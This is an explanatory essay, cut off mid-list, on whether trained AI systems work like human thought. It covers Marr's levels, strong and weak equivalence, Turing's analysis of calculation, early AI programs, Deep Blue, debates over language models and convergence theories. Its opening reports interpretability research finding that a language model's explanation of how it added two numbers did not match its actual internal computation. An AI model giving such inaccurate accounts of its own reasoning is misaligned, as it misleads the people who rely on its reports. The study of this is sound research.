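# Whether machine-learning systems built from human-made methods work in a fundamentally different way from human thought

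## What people design in a learning system, and what training produces

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from a programmer's explicit instructions. People choose the form of the program and write the rule by which it changes as it processes data, and for many systems they also wrote the data. Whether the finished system works anything like human thought is a separate question, and researchers in AI, psychology and philosophy disagree about it.

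In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model (a program that produces text) that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is roughly what a person would say. But when they traced the computation inside the model, they found a different procedure, which estimates the sum and works out its last digit separately.

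The person and the model gave the same answer and explained it the same way. Whether they did the same thing beyond that depends on what one means by "human-made", "the same" and "human thought", each of which has more than one meaning.

### Three ways for a system to be human-made

In a classical program, people write every step. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, could solve a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person canoe without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either side. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, the program set subgoals and used rules of thumb to search through the possible crossings. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, applied rules that its builders wrote from interviews with expert diagnosticians,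 so anyone who wondered why it reached a diagnosis could look up the rule behind it.

Even when a person writes every step of a program, those steps need not be the ones human thought follows. ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, fitted users' sentences into templates and sent back replies so convincing that some users refused to believe it was a machine. Weizenbaum wrote all of it, but he never intended it as a model of how people understand language, as Dawson's textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* points out.

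In most current AI, people write much less. They design a network and a learning rule, and training sets the numbers inside the network. A *neural network* is a large arrangement of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight* set in training, adds up the results and passes on a number, called its *activation*, that depends on the total. Activations change with every input, while weights normally stay fixed after training. Designers decide how many units there are and how they connect, which is the network's *architecture*.

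The usual training rule is *gradient descent*. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

A single unit with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and output *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* can learn to add. Both weights start at 0. Given the inputs 3 and 2, the unit outputs 0 instead of 5, so the squared error is 25. The slope of the error is −30 for the first weight and −20 for the second. With a step size of 0.01, the weights move to 0.3 and 0.2, the output rises to 1.3 and the squared error falls to 13.69. After enough rounds of this on many different small sums, both weights settle at 1, the only pair of values that gets every sum right. The designer chose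 the form of the unit, the measure of error and the rule for correcting it, but training on the examples produced the final weights.

One can read the solution directly from two weights, but a language model has billions. It also does not receive the number 36 as a quantity. Modern language models are *transformers*, a network design from 2017. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that a transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identifying numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, a *vector*, which the network changes layer by layer.

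Some of those layers are *attention* layers, which contain *attention heads* that move information from one position in the text to another. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both sport and animals. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention can add information from it to the vector for "bat", and the animal features drop away. Other layers, between the attention layers, process each position separately. At the end, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. During training, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

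Developers usually follow this with *fine-tuning*, further training for a narrower purpose. They may train the model to follow instructions, give the kind of answer human raters prefer, or write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

No one writes a procedure for adding two-digit numbers at any point in this process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that models develop their own strategies during training, and that the company's developers cannot simply read those strategies off. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to evolution, which produces intricate results from simple basic principles. A *method* is a procedure that people devised, such as gradient descent or the transformer design. A *mechanism* is the set of parts and steps by which a particular system actually produces its output, whether or not anyone designed them. The two are more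 or less the same in a classical program, but with a trained network, people know the method completely and may know very little about the mechanism.

People can also make a system by supplying what it imitates. Language models train mostly on things that people wrote. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) calls this material the traces of human thinking. It includes finished papers and published code, but mostly lacks the abandoned attempts and colleagues' objections. Anthropic suggests that when the model described carrying the 1 in the sum from the start of this section, it may have been simulating explanations that people have written, whereas it had to learn the adding itself without such hints. If that is right, human text supplied the explanation fairly directly, but shaped the mechanism only by setting answers for the model to match.

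A system can be human-made in one of these ways and not in another. People wrote the steps of the General Problem Solver, which had no training. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that could improve by playing a slightly altered copy of itself and keeping the winner's settings. This required a human-written learning rule but no record of human play, and the program eventually outplayed Samuel. A language model learns from human data using a human-written learning rule, but nobody wrote its steps. Anyone who argues from the fact that people made a system therefore has to specify whether they mean its steps, its learning rule or its data, because only in the first case did people directly choose the steps the machine follows.

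### What it takes for two systems to do the same thing

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes to solve it. The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. When a child adds on paper, the computational level is the relation between two numbers and their sum, the algorithmic level is working from right to left and carrying, and the implementational level is the child's neurons and the pencil.

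Engineers know something about a language model at all three levels: they understand the chips, wrote the software, and chose the training objective. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the model's abilities are hard to predict from any of this. The software specifies a series of matrix multiplications that has the same form whether the model is adding or rhyming. The objective is to predict the next token, which does not describe the problem the model solves when that token is a sum. The missing description is at the middle level, where one would describe the procedure that the weights encode.

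Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that other theorists drew up schemes parallel to Marr's. One of them was the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whose terms are commonly used to judge whether two systems do the same thing. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. For *strong equivalence*, Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, also requires that they use the same algorithm and the same data structures. Because an algorithm consists of basic operations, the two systems must also have the same basic operations available, which Pylyshyn calls their functional architecture. Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1973), in *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation*, credit the distinction to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose *Psychological Explanation* came out in 1968.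 Pylyshyn developed it in a 1984 book and restated it in a conference talk.

Suppose two programs sort the list 4, 3, 1, 2. The first inserts each new item into its place among the items already sorted, as many card players do. Its list goes from 4, 3, 1, 2 to 3, 4, 1, 2, then to 1, 3, 4, 2, and then to 1, 2, 3, 4. The second finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it to the front of the unsorted part. Its list goes from 4, 3, 1, 2 to 1, 3, 4, 2, then to 1, 2, 4, 3, and then to 1, 2, 3, 4. The programs are weakly equivalent because they produce the same result for any list, but they are not strongly equivalent because they reach it by different steps.

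The programs produce identical sorted lists, but timing them might tell them apart. On a list of 100 items that is already in order, the first program needs 99 comparisons to confirm that nothing has to move. The second searches the whole remainder every time and makes 4,950. Psychologists also use timing to work out which method people are using. Dawson describes an experiment in which Saul Sternberg had participants memorise a short list and then decide whether a test item had been on it. If people stop scanning when they find a match, they should scan only half the list on average before answering "yes", and the time for "yes" should rise half as steeply as the time for "no" as lists get longer. Sternberg found that the two rose equally steeply, as they would if people scan the whole list every time.

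That result counts against one rival procedure, but Buller points out in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that if any algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many others do too. Buller also discusses a computer that seems to copy its input, returning 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. For the input 6 it returns 126, because its rule is (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*, and the product is zero for the inputs 1 to 5. Agreement on a handful of tests therefore does not establish even weak equivalence. If a programmer replaced the final *n* with 2*n* − *n*, the steps would change but every output would stay the same, so the two programs would be weakly but not strongly equivalent.

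How much this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Functionalists identify a mental state by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the more radical functionalists thought weak equivalence was enough to explain the mind. The paper rejects this view because a system can imitate a capacity without using the same principles. Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence too demanding for comparing brains with computers. Pylyshyn did allow that one machine could emulate the basic operations of another, in which case strong equivalence could hold for the emulated system only. By that reasoning, the brain should be compared with the network rather than the chip it runs on.

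### Two senses of "human thought"

"Human thought" can also mean more than one thing. It can mean the ordinary processes of the brain, such as recognising a face or following a sentence, which nobody teaches step by step and people cannot describe how they perform. It can also mean procedures that people learn and follow deliberately, such as long multiplication. These procedures are human inventions, and they vary from person to person. To add 36 and 59, one person carries the 1, while another adds 60 to 36 and subtracts 1.

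Pylyshyn similarly distinguishes a system that contains and uses an explicit rule from one that only behaves in accordance with a rule. Early vision behaves as though it assumed that light usually comes from above, but on Pylyshyn's account the visual system contains no explicit statement of that assumption. Sherlock Holmes, by contrast, uses his beliefs about criminals to interpret a clue, and would reach a different conclusion if he held different beliefs. This distinction does not exactly match the one between the two senses of "human thought", because Pylyshyn thinks explicit representations are used in reasoning generally, not only in procedures learned at school.

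Computer design draws heavily on deliberate human thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Alan Turing arrived at the abstract machine behind modern computing by reflecting on idealised people carrying out symbolic procedures. A program that adds by carrying therefore has something in common with a schoolchild who adds the same way. But to add on paper, the child must also recognise a 6 and recall that 6 and 9 make 15, and the program may have nothing in common with whatever makes those abilities possible.

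There are four competing views on how the mechanisms of trained systems relate to human thought. One is that machine processes are continuous with human thought, because people devised the methods and produced most of the data. Another is that hard tasks push systems towards the same solutions, whatever their origin. A third, more sceptical view is that trained machines work by mechanisms different in kind from those of human thought, however closely their outputs match people's. The fourth is that the answer depends on the level of description and the ability in question.

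## The view that machines built from human methods extend human thought

The case for treating machine-learning systems as extensions of human thought rests on where those systems come from. This argument from origin runs as follows:

1. Every step that a machine-learning system takes is a procedure that people devised, or the product of one.
2. Carrying out a procedure that people devised is a form of human thought.
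3. Therefore, what the system does is not different in kind from human thought.

Both sides agree that people built these systems but disagree about whether that fact is enough to establish how the systems work. The argument also has a gap, because its first premise covers the products of human procedures while its second covers only the procedures. The gap does not matter for programs in which a person wrote every step, so the argument is strongest for these programs and for the idealised machine that preceded them.

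### Turing's human computer

In 1936 a computer was a person who did calculations by hand for a living, and thousands of them worked in business, government and research. That year the mathematician Alan Turing worked out exactly what such a person could do by following fixed rules. He wanted to know whether there is a method that can tell, for any formula of a standard logical system, whether the formula is provable. To show that there is none, he first had to define what counts as a method.

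The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the informal idea of an *effective method*, which Turing made precise. An effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions that produce the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A person could in principle follow them with only paper and pencil, and without any insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an effective method, but "look for an elegant proof" is not, because following that instruction takes insight.

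Turing's paper, which Epstein and Carnielli (1989) excerpt in *Turing and Post on Computability*, starts from a person writing symbols on squared paper. Turing lays the squares out in a single row, as a tape, and then considers the person's limits. The person can use only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The person can also take in only so many squares at a glance, and so can't see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing assumes, for similar reasons, that only finitely many "states of mind" matter to the calculation.

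The person's next step in the calculation depends on their current state of mind and the symbols they are looking at. Turing breaks the work down until each step either changes one symbol or shifts attention to a nearby square, and may also change the person's state of mind. The machine's design follows directly from this analysis. It scans the squares the person would look at and has one internal setting for each of the person's states of mind.

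To add 1 to 299, a clerk starts at the right-hand digit, keeping in mind that there is still a 1 to add. If the digit is a 9, the clerk changes it to 0 and moves one square to the left, still with a 1 to add. If it is any other digit, the clerk raises it by 1 and stops. The number goes from 299 to 290, then to 200, then to 300. Turing's machine makes the same changes on its tape, with an internal setting in place of the clerk's thought that there is still a 1 to add.

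The logician Emil Post independently published a very similar analysis the same year, in which a "worker" moves along a row of boxes, marking and erasing them. Post wanted the system to have psychological fidelity as well as logical power. So two founding accounts of computation began as descriptions of a person at work. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, quotes the logician Robin Gandy's observation that Turing's analysis never refers to calculating machines, and that Turing machines appear only as its result. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose Cambridge lectures Turing attended in 1939, made the point more bluntly: "These machines are humans who calculate." Turing later explained electronic computers to the public as machines intended to carry out any operation that a human computer could.

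This is the best support for the second premise. When a clerk and a machine add 1 to 299 by this procedure, they make the same changes to the same symbols in the same order. Their written steps match as closely as Pylyshyn's strong equivalence requires.

This matches only one kind of human thought, though. An effective method by definition needs no insight, and Turing described the problems that an early electronic computer could solve as those that clerks could solve "working to fixed rules, and without understanding". His second version of the analysis removes the state of mind altogether. In it, the clerk can leave after every step and forget everything, as long as he leaves written instructions for continuing, because the instructions and the symbols on the tape together determine the next step. The correspondence between clerk and machine therefore holds whatever happens in the clerk's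 head, but it does not cover how the clerk recognises a 9 or understands the instructions.

Kurt Gödel thought Turing had overlooked that people understand abstract terms more and more precisely as they use them, so the number of distinguishable states of mind may grow without limit. Lupacchini defends Turing by arguing that he was analysing a person calculating, and that the limits on that activity are real. This defence seems right, but it also shows how narrow Turing's result is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly corrects writers who treat the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, as proof that a computer could simulate the brain. Turing's and Alonzo Church's arguments were about human calculation and do not support that conclusion.

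Wittgenstein did not mean that calculating machines are people. He asked elsewhere whether a calculating machine calculates at all, and held that signs belong to mathematics only if people also use them outside it, for instance to count chairs.

### Programs modelled on people's spoken reports

In the 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw tried to write programs that could look for a solution when no rule guarantees one. To find out what steps people take, Newell and Simon had them think aloud as they worked on logic problems, and in one case as a man chose a move in the middle of a chess game, and transcribed what they said. They wanted to write a program whose steps would match such a transcript in detail.

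Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) treated a program of this kind as a theory of the person. An experimenter can check its predictions, such as which problems the person will solve and how long each will take compared with the others. They also expected important similarities among the programs one person uses for different tasks, and among the programs different people use for the same task.

The General Problem Solver, the program that could solve the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, works by *means-ends analysis*. It compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If it cannot apply the operation yet, it sets a subgoal of making the operation applicable and works on that first.

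In one run the program had to turn the formula "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using a fixed list of rules for rewriting formulas:

- R is on the left in the first formula and on the right in the second. A rule allows the program to swap the two sides of an "and", which gives "(if not-P then Q) and R".
- The left-hand part now contains "if ... then" where the target has "or". Another rule turns "if not-P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
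- P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule also works on "or", so the program applies it to the left-hand part and gets "(Q or P) and R".

The program printed each goal as it worked. According to the reference page *General Problem Solver*, the last of these swaps took it from goal 12 to goal 16, where it compared the two formulas and printed "Identical, QED".

A student doing the same exercise might well say "I need to get the R over to the other side", and Newell and Simon built the program from remarks like that. They tried to copy a procedure that people already used, rather than just devise one, and then compared the copy with the original.

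That makes the General Problem Solver a much better candidate for human-like thought than ELIZA, the conversation program that fitted sentences into templates, although people wrote every step of both. But the evidence that the General Problem Solver solves problems as people do is its match with the transcripts, which would be just as good evidence if someone had stumbled on the program by accident. The transcripts are also limited, because they leave out whatever people cannot put into words, such as how a student sees at a glance that the R is on the wrong side.

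### Deep Blue and the difference between devising a procedure and thinking by it

Cheok and Zhang (2019), in *Robots and Humans*, write that many AI researchers originally dreamed of modelling machines on human thought processes, and discuss the extent to which very different methods proved more successful. The best-known case is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Deep Blue clearly satisfies the first premise of the argument from origin, since people wrote its search procedure and designed its special-purpose chips, and grandmasters helped to tune how it evaluated positions.

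At the core of Deep Blue's play is *minimax*, a rule for choosing a move on the assumption that the opponent will reply as well as possible. Suppose White has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four positions that could result, with higher numbers better for White:

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | What the move is worth |
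|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Black will choose whichever reply leaves White worse off, so each move is worth the lower of its two scores. White should play A, even though the best position comes after B.

*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same decision with less work. The program examines A first and finds it is worth 3. It then looks at Black's first reply to B and finds a 2. Black can hold White to 2 or less after B, so B cannot be better than A whatever the other reply leads to, and the program drops B without scoring the 9.

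Alpha-beta pruning skips one position out of four here, but the share it skips grows quickly with depth. If every position offers 35 moves, looking two moves ahead for each side means scoring 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 positions, or about 1.5 million. Pruning can cut that to 2,449 if the program always tries the best move first. Programs rarely do, but a good guess at the order of moves still gives much of the benefit.

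Deep Blue could examine about 200 million chess positions a second, or 36 billion if it had three minutes for a move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot describes an earlier study in which he asked players, some of them among the best in the world, to think aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position. They typically examined a few dozen positions, and seldom more than a hundred. The grandmasters did not look much further ahead than weaker players or consider many more moves, but the moves they considered were better from the start, apparently because long experience let them recognise what mattered in the position.

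Deep Blue looked at hundreds of millions of times as many positions as a grandmaster does. Chess players also look ahead and drop a move once they see a strong reply to it, so they do something loosely like alpha-beta pruning, which counts in favour of Deep Blue as a model of human thought. But a grandmaster's skill lies mostly in not needing to consider most moves. Deep Blue was much worse at identifying which moves matter, and made up for it by searching far more than any person could. AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself, plays well while examining far fewer positions than programs that search as Deep Blue did.

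Devising alpha-beta pruning took human thought, because someone had to see that the positions it skips can never change the decision. Deep Blue skips them by comparing two numbers, without going through that reasoning. The engineers' thinking went into the procedure, but that does not mean the procedure reproduces how they think. A pocket calculator, for example, does not add the way its designer does.

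A person can also carry out a chess program by hand. In 1952 Turing played a colleague, Alick Glennie, by working out each move on paper from a program Turing had written. Each move took about half an hour, and Turing lost. He was certainly thinking during the game, but as a clerk does, because he had to play whatever move the arithmetic gave, even if he could see a better one. So the second premise is true in the sense that Turing's own analysis supports, which is that carrying out a procedure is one form of human thought. It does not follow that a machine carrying out a chess procedure thinks about chess as a person does.

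A defender of the argument could widen "human thought" to include anything a person could do by following instructions. The conclusion would then hold, but it would apply to every program, even one that sorts a list, so it would no longer distinguish a machine that works like a chess master from one that does not.

### What trained systems inherit from people

The first premise is also doubtful for trained systems, because people chose only the learning rule, not the steps that training found. The premise covers those steps by including the products of human procedures, but products need not work like the procedures that made them. Breeders decide which racehorses to mate using methods that people worked out over centuries, yet the way a racehorse gallops is not one of those methods. Extending the argument to trained systems requires showing that some part of human thought is present in the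 product.

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson objects to comparing future AI to an alien invasion and argues that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for behaviour in that person and their descendants. By this definition, Hanson argues, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and inquiry. If AIs build further AIs and pass those tendencies on, the line of descent continues.

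In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defines descendants as later things that an earlier thing causes and that share its tendencies. The definition is so broad that if someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically the person's descendants, though Hanson considers them poor ones because they share few features with the person and soon stop moving. A novel can also be a descendant of its author. Advanced AIs would be much better descendants because they take on nearly everything in human culture that they can.

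Readers objected that biologists use the word "descendant" for biological offspring, and that AIs would not think as people do or have brains that work like theirs. Hanson's claim can be true even if the second objection is right, but only because the claim is not about mechanism. Hanson allows that descendants may differ greatly from their ancestors, expects AIs to create new kinds of minds, and says that they may inherit human behaviour without the DNA that encodes it in people. Someone who thinks that machines and people work differently inside would also expect the same behaviour to have a different encoding. Hanson is mainly concerned with how people should feel about AI, and ancestry may matter more to that question than mechanism does.

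The AI researcher Jacob Cannell makes a claim about mechanism in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He starts from *distillation*, in which engineers train one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another. They can copy networks this way without seeing the weights, if they have enough examples of the networks' inputs and outputs. Cannell argues that the networks being copied can be human brains. People produce text by thinking, so he considers a language model that learns to predict the text to be partly a distillation of human minds.

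Cannell thought this explained why the language models of the time seemed so human in both their strengths and their weaknesses. They could write poems and code, but they had trouble multiplying large numbers and responded to flattery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that advanced AI will kill everyone, had described a vast space of possible minds in which human minds occupy a tiny corner. An AI picked at random from that space would almost certainly be nothing like a person. Cannell replied that the size of the space does not matter, because engineers who train an AI on human text are not picking at random.

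Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* similarly argues that what a sufficiently capable AI learns from matters more than its transistors, network design or gradient descent. Viteri also lists evidence against this view, including that even large models fresh from training on text seem "pretty alien".

Distillation is a good description of training on human text, but a distilled network doesn't necessarily take the same steps as the original. Engineers train the new network to match the original's outputs, often to copy a large network into a smaller one with a different design. If this succeeds, the copy comes closer to weak equivalence with the original. Human text also provides less information than engineers usually have for distillation. They can train one network on another's probabilities for every possible next word, whereas a page of writing shows only the word that the writer chose.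 The text also comes from many people, so there is no single brain that the network copies. Cannell estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, may have trained on as much text as 1,000 people take in over their lifetimes.

### Predicting what people write without thinking as they do

Yudkowsky had argued earlier the same year, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), that training on human text gives no reason to expect a model to think like a human. His main point is that predicting what someone will write can be a different and harder task than writing it. This bears directly on the distillation claim, though the essay does not mention Cannell.

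Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list could have picked 101 and 103, multiplied them, and written 10403, 101, 103. A model that reads from left to right gets 10403 first and has to factor it to predict the next number, which the author never had to do. As the primes get larger, factoring their product soon becomes practically impossible, although multiplying them is still easy.

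Yudkowsky argues that predicting ordinary writing can also be harder than producing it. Scientists can write a results section by reporting what they observed, but a model has to predict those results. People spend hours revising a passage that a model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of layers for each token. A model also predicts text better if it can anticipate people's mistakes, which doesn't require being prone to them, just as an actress can predict and perform someone's errors without being prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that because the task is different from being a human, and harder, it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as humans do.

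Some readers of the essay thought this conclusion went too far. One pointed out that if the question is how a model thinks, it matters whether the task is different, not how difficult it is. The same reader added that being a person has no ceiling at human intelligence either, since cleverer people are better at it. Defenders read the essay as making the narrower point that training keeps rewarding a model for better predictions even after it reaches human ability. That point is sound, but it concerns how capable a model can become, and a system could surpass people by doing the same thing better than they do.

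The list of primes supports Yudkowsky's case better than the argument about difficulty does. The writer multiplies the primes, while the predictor has to factor their product, so the two take different steps to produce the same line of text. But much of what people write is not like that. The best way to predict the next line of an argument might be to follow the argument, which is roughly what its author did. The essay shows that human text sometimes demands a procedure that no human author used, but it doesn't measure how often.

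*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) makes the objection more general, arguing that a system can predict a process well without resembling it inside. A programmer can often work out in their head what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine instructions and executing them one by one, as the computer does. The post also gives the example of a hypothetical language model that aliens have trained on their own civilisation's writing. Cannell's view implies that this model would be more like the aliens than like a language model trained on human text. If the reverse is true, network design and training matter more than whose text the model is trained on. The post attributes the human-like errors that impressed Cannell to models and humans having a similar level of skill at the task, an argument that sceptics have since taken further.

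In online discussion, Cannell answered objections of this kind by arguing that text encodes human thoughts, because every word of it passed through a brain before it was written. The encoding is incomplete, but with enough data a learner can fill in the gaps, much as one can reconstruct an image from a small fraction of its pixels. Cannell added that language models and brains learn from basically the same data with similar objectives. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* supports the claim about objectives, arguing that a person is a predictor of the next piece of sensory information in whatever sense a language model is just a predictor of the next token.

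One critic replied that this argument would also apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which works by checking every program that could have produced the data so far and giving the most weight to the simplest. It too would learn from the same data and be designed to predict what comes next, but nobody would expect it to work like a brain. Cannell answered that such a predictor would end up recreating human brains inside itself, since they produced the text. The critic accepted this but thought it made the case against Cannell, because people do not predict each other by running exact simulations of each other's brains. A system that did so would represent the world in a very unhuman way, even if it contained recreated human brains.

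The critic is right that shared data and a shared objective do not determine the mechanism. But real networks have too little computing power to simulate whole brains, so they need shortcuts. Human text may well push them towards the shortcuts that people use, and Cannell believes that physical limits on efficient computation push brains and networks towards the same solutions anyway. Cannell's argument, however, does not depend on the networks' human origin, because if efficiency alone leads to human-like solutions, it would do so even in a network that no human had designed and that had never been trained on human text.

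### Following the machine's steps by hand

One part of the argument from origin applies to trained systems as well as to hand-written programs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person could follow the instructions of any Turing-machine program without insight or ingenuity. Training a language model and running it on a digital computer both amount to executing such a program, so a person can understand and perform every operation involved.

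A person checking one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to search the 36 billion positions that Deep Blue could examine for a single move. A small language model with a billion weights performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, which would take a person about 63 years by hand at one operation a second.

A person could in principle do this calculation, so no single step in the machine is beyond human understanding, and machines are not alien in that way. But the same is true of a program that forecasts the weather. Doing the calculation also wouldn't teach the person much about the model. After 63 years of multiplying and adding, they would have the next token but might still have no idea what procedure the weights encode.

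Defenders of the argument make a stronger point when they note that much of skilled human thought is itself learned procedure. Almost everyone who does long division learned from a teacher or a book to follow steps that someone else devised, and nobody doubts that they are thinking. So the fact that a machine's procedures came from someone else is no reason to deny that it thinks. When a program and a student use the same steps for long division, they do so because the steps have a shared origin.

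Language models can learn procedures of this kind from text that shows the working, such as schoolbooks. A model that writes out a long multiplication line by line is following the school procedure on the page. The mechanism it uses to produce each digit came from training, and may or may not resemble anything in a student's head.

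## The view that the same tasks lead to the same solutions

The second view holds that trained systems resemble human thought because of the demands of the task, not because of their human origin. Similarly, birds and bats both have wings because both have to stay in the air, although their last common ancestor had none.

Artificial networks sometimes develop similarities to the brain that nobody built in. People have brain areas that respond more to faces than to other things, and researchers have long wondered whether people are born with them. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes how the psychologist Katharina Dobs and her team trained a network to recognise 450 kinds of object and to name 1,700 celebrities. Apart from the many celebrities, nothing in the training singled out faces. The team then used *ablation*, which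 means disabling parts of a system to see what they contribute. Disabling some units made the network worse at recognising either faces or objects, but not both, so it had developed separate units for the two.

The team also trained a network to categorise food. They expected no separate units this time, because nobody had evidence of a food area in the brain, but the network developed them anyway. Other teams have since found areas for food in the human brain.

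Researchers call it *convergence* when systems with different origins arrive at similar representations or steps. A *representation* is an internal state that carries information the system uses.

### Why a harder task leaves fewer solutions

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins explain convergence with the *contravariance principle*. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so any two systems that succeed at it are more likely to be similar in important respects. One task is harder than another, in this sense, if everything that solves the first also solves the second.

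The unit that learned to add, whose output is *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, illustrates this. Suppose its only task is to output 5 for the inputs 3 and 2. Weights of 1 and 1 work, but so do 3 and −2, 0 and 2.5, and infinitely many other pairs. Two units that start training from different weights will probably end up with different weights. Now suppose the unit must also output 5 for the inputs 1 and 4. The weights 3 and −2 give −5, and 0 and 2.5 give 10. Only 1 and 1 meet both requirements, so any two units that meet them have the same weights.

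But this unit has only two weights. If the designer adds a second unit that multiplies the first one's output by a third weight, many combinations of weights add perfectly. The first unit can double both inputs and the second can halve the total, or the first can triple them and the second can divide by three. A hard task therefore pushes systems towards weak equivalence, which means giving the same outputs for the same inputs, but a further limit, such as one on size, is needed to push them towards the same steps.

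Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the informal principle into theorems by adding a limit of this kind. They consider *minimal* networks, which have no units to spare, and measure a task's difficulty by how many units a layer needs to perform it. Two networks match loosely at a layer if each activation in one is a weighted sum of the other's activations, plus a constant. Their first theorem is that if two networks match loosely at two neighbouring layers, the individual units that the task uses must also match one to one, apart from scaling.

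The proof depends on what units do with their totals. Many pass on the total if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Suppose the two units in one network have totals *x* and *y*, and those in another have *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. One can work out either pair from the other, so the networks match loosely. But the first network passes on 0 and 0 both for an input where *x* is −1 and *y* is 0 and for an input where *x* is 0 and *y* is −1. The second network passes on 0 and 0 for the first input, but 0 and 1 for the second. No calculation on the first network's activations can recover this difference, so the loose match fails at the next layer.

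Yamins and Nayebi's second theorem is that, for minimal networks and hard tasks, a loose match at the last layer extends back through all the earlier layers. They conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable.

That conclusion goes further than the theorems. They apply to layered networks of similar design, and much of the dispute is about whether the brain is enough like one of these. They also guarantee less when a network has more units than the task needs. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs only 300, the first theorem guarantees a match for 300 and allows the other 700 to differ.

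### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) expect large models to converge on similar representations, even though they may well have units to spare. Models that learn from varied data are in effect solving many tasks at once, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A larger model is also more likely to be able to reach the best solution, if there is one. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones, and the paper suggests that this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

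Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is stronger than the contravariance principle because it specifies the solution networks are converging on, a shared statistical model of reality. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real objects. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and sentences to these shadows, and argue that a network trained on either can learn a model of the world that produced both.

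"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves a version of this view for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Suppose two events each occur in a tenth of all moments, and occur together in four hundredths. That is four times as often as if they were unrelated, when they would occur together in only one hundredth. One common kind of training makes the similarity between two items' vectors equal the logarithm of this ratio, plus a constant. Because each event has one picture and one sentence, the ratio is 4 for both the pictures and the sentences, so networks trained on either end up with the same similarities.

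Huh and colleagues accept that networks with different information cannot fully converge. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a picture.

To measure how similar real networks are, they had to compare vectors of different lengths whose individual numbers have nothing to do with each other. They solved this by comparing which items each network treats as similar:

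1. Give a set of pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, and record the vector for each.
2. Within each model, calculate how similar every two items are by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding up the results.
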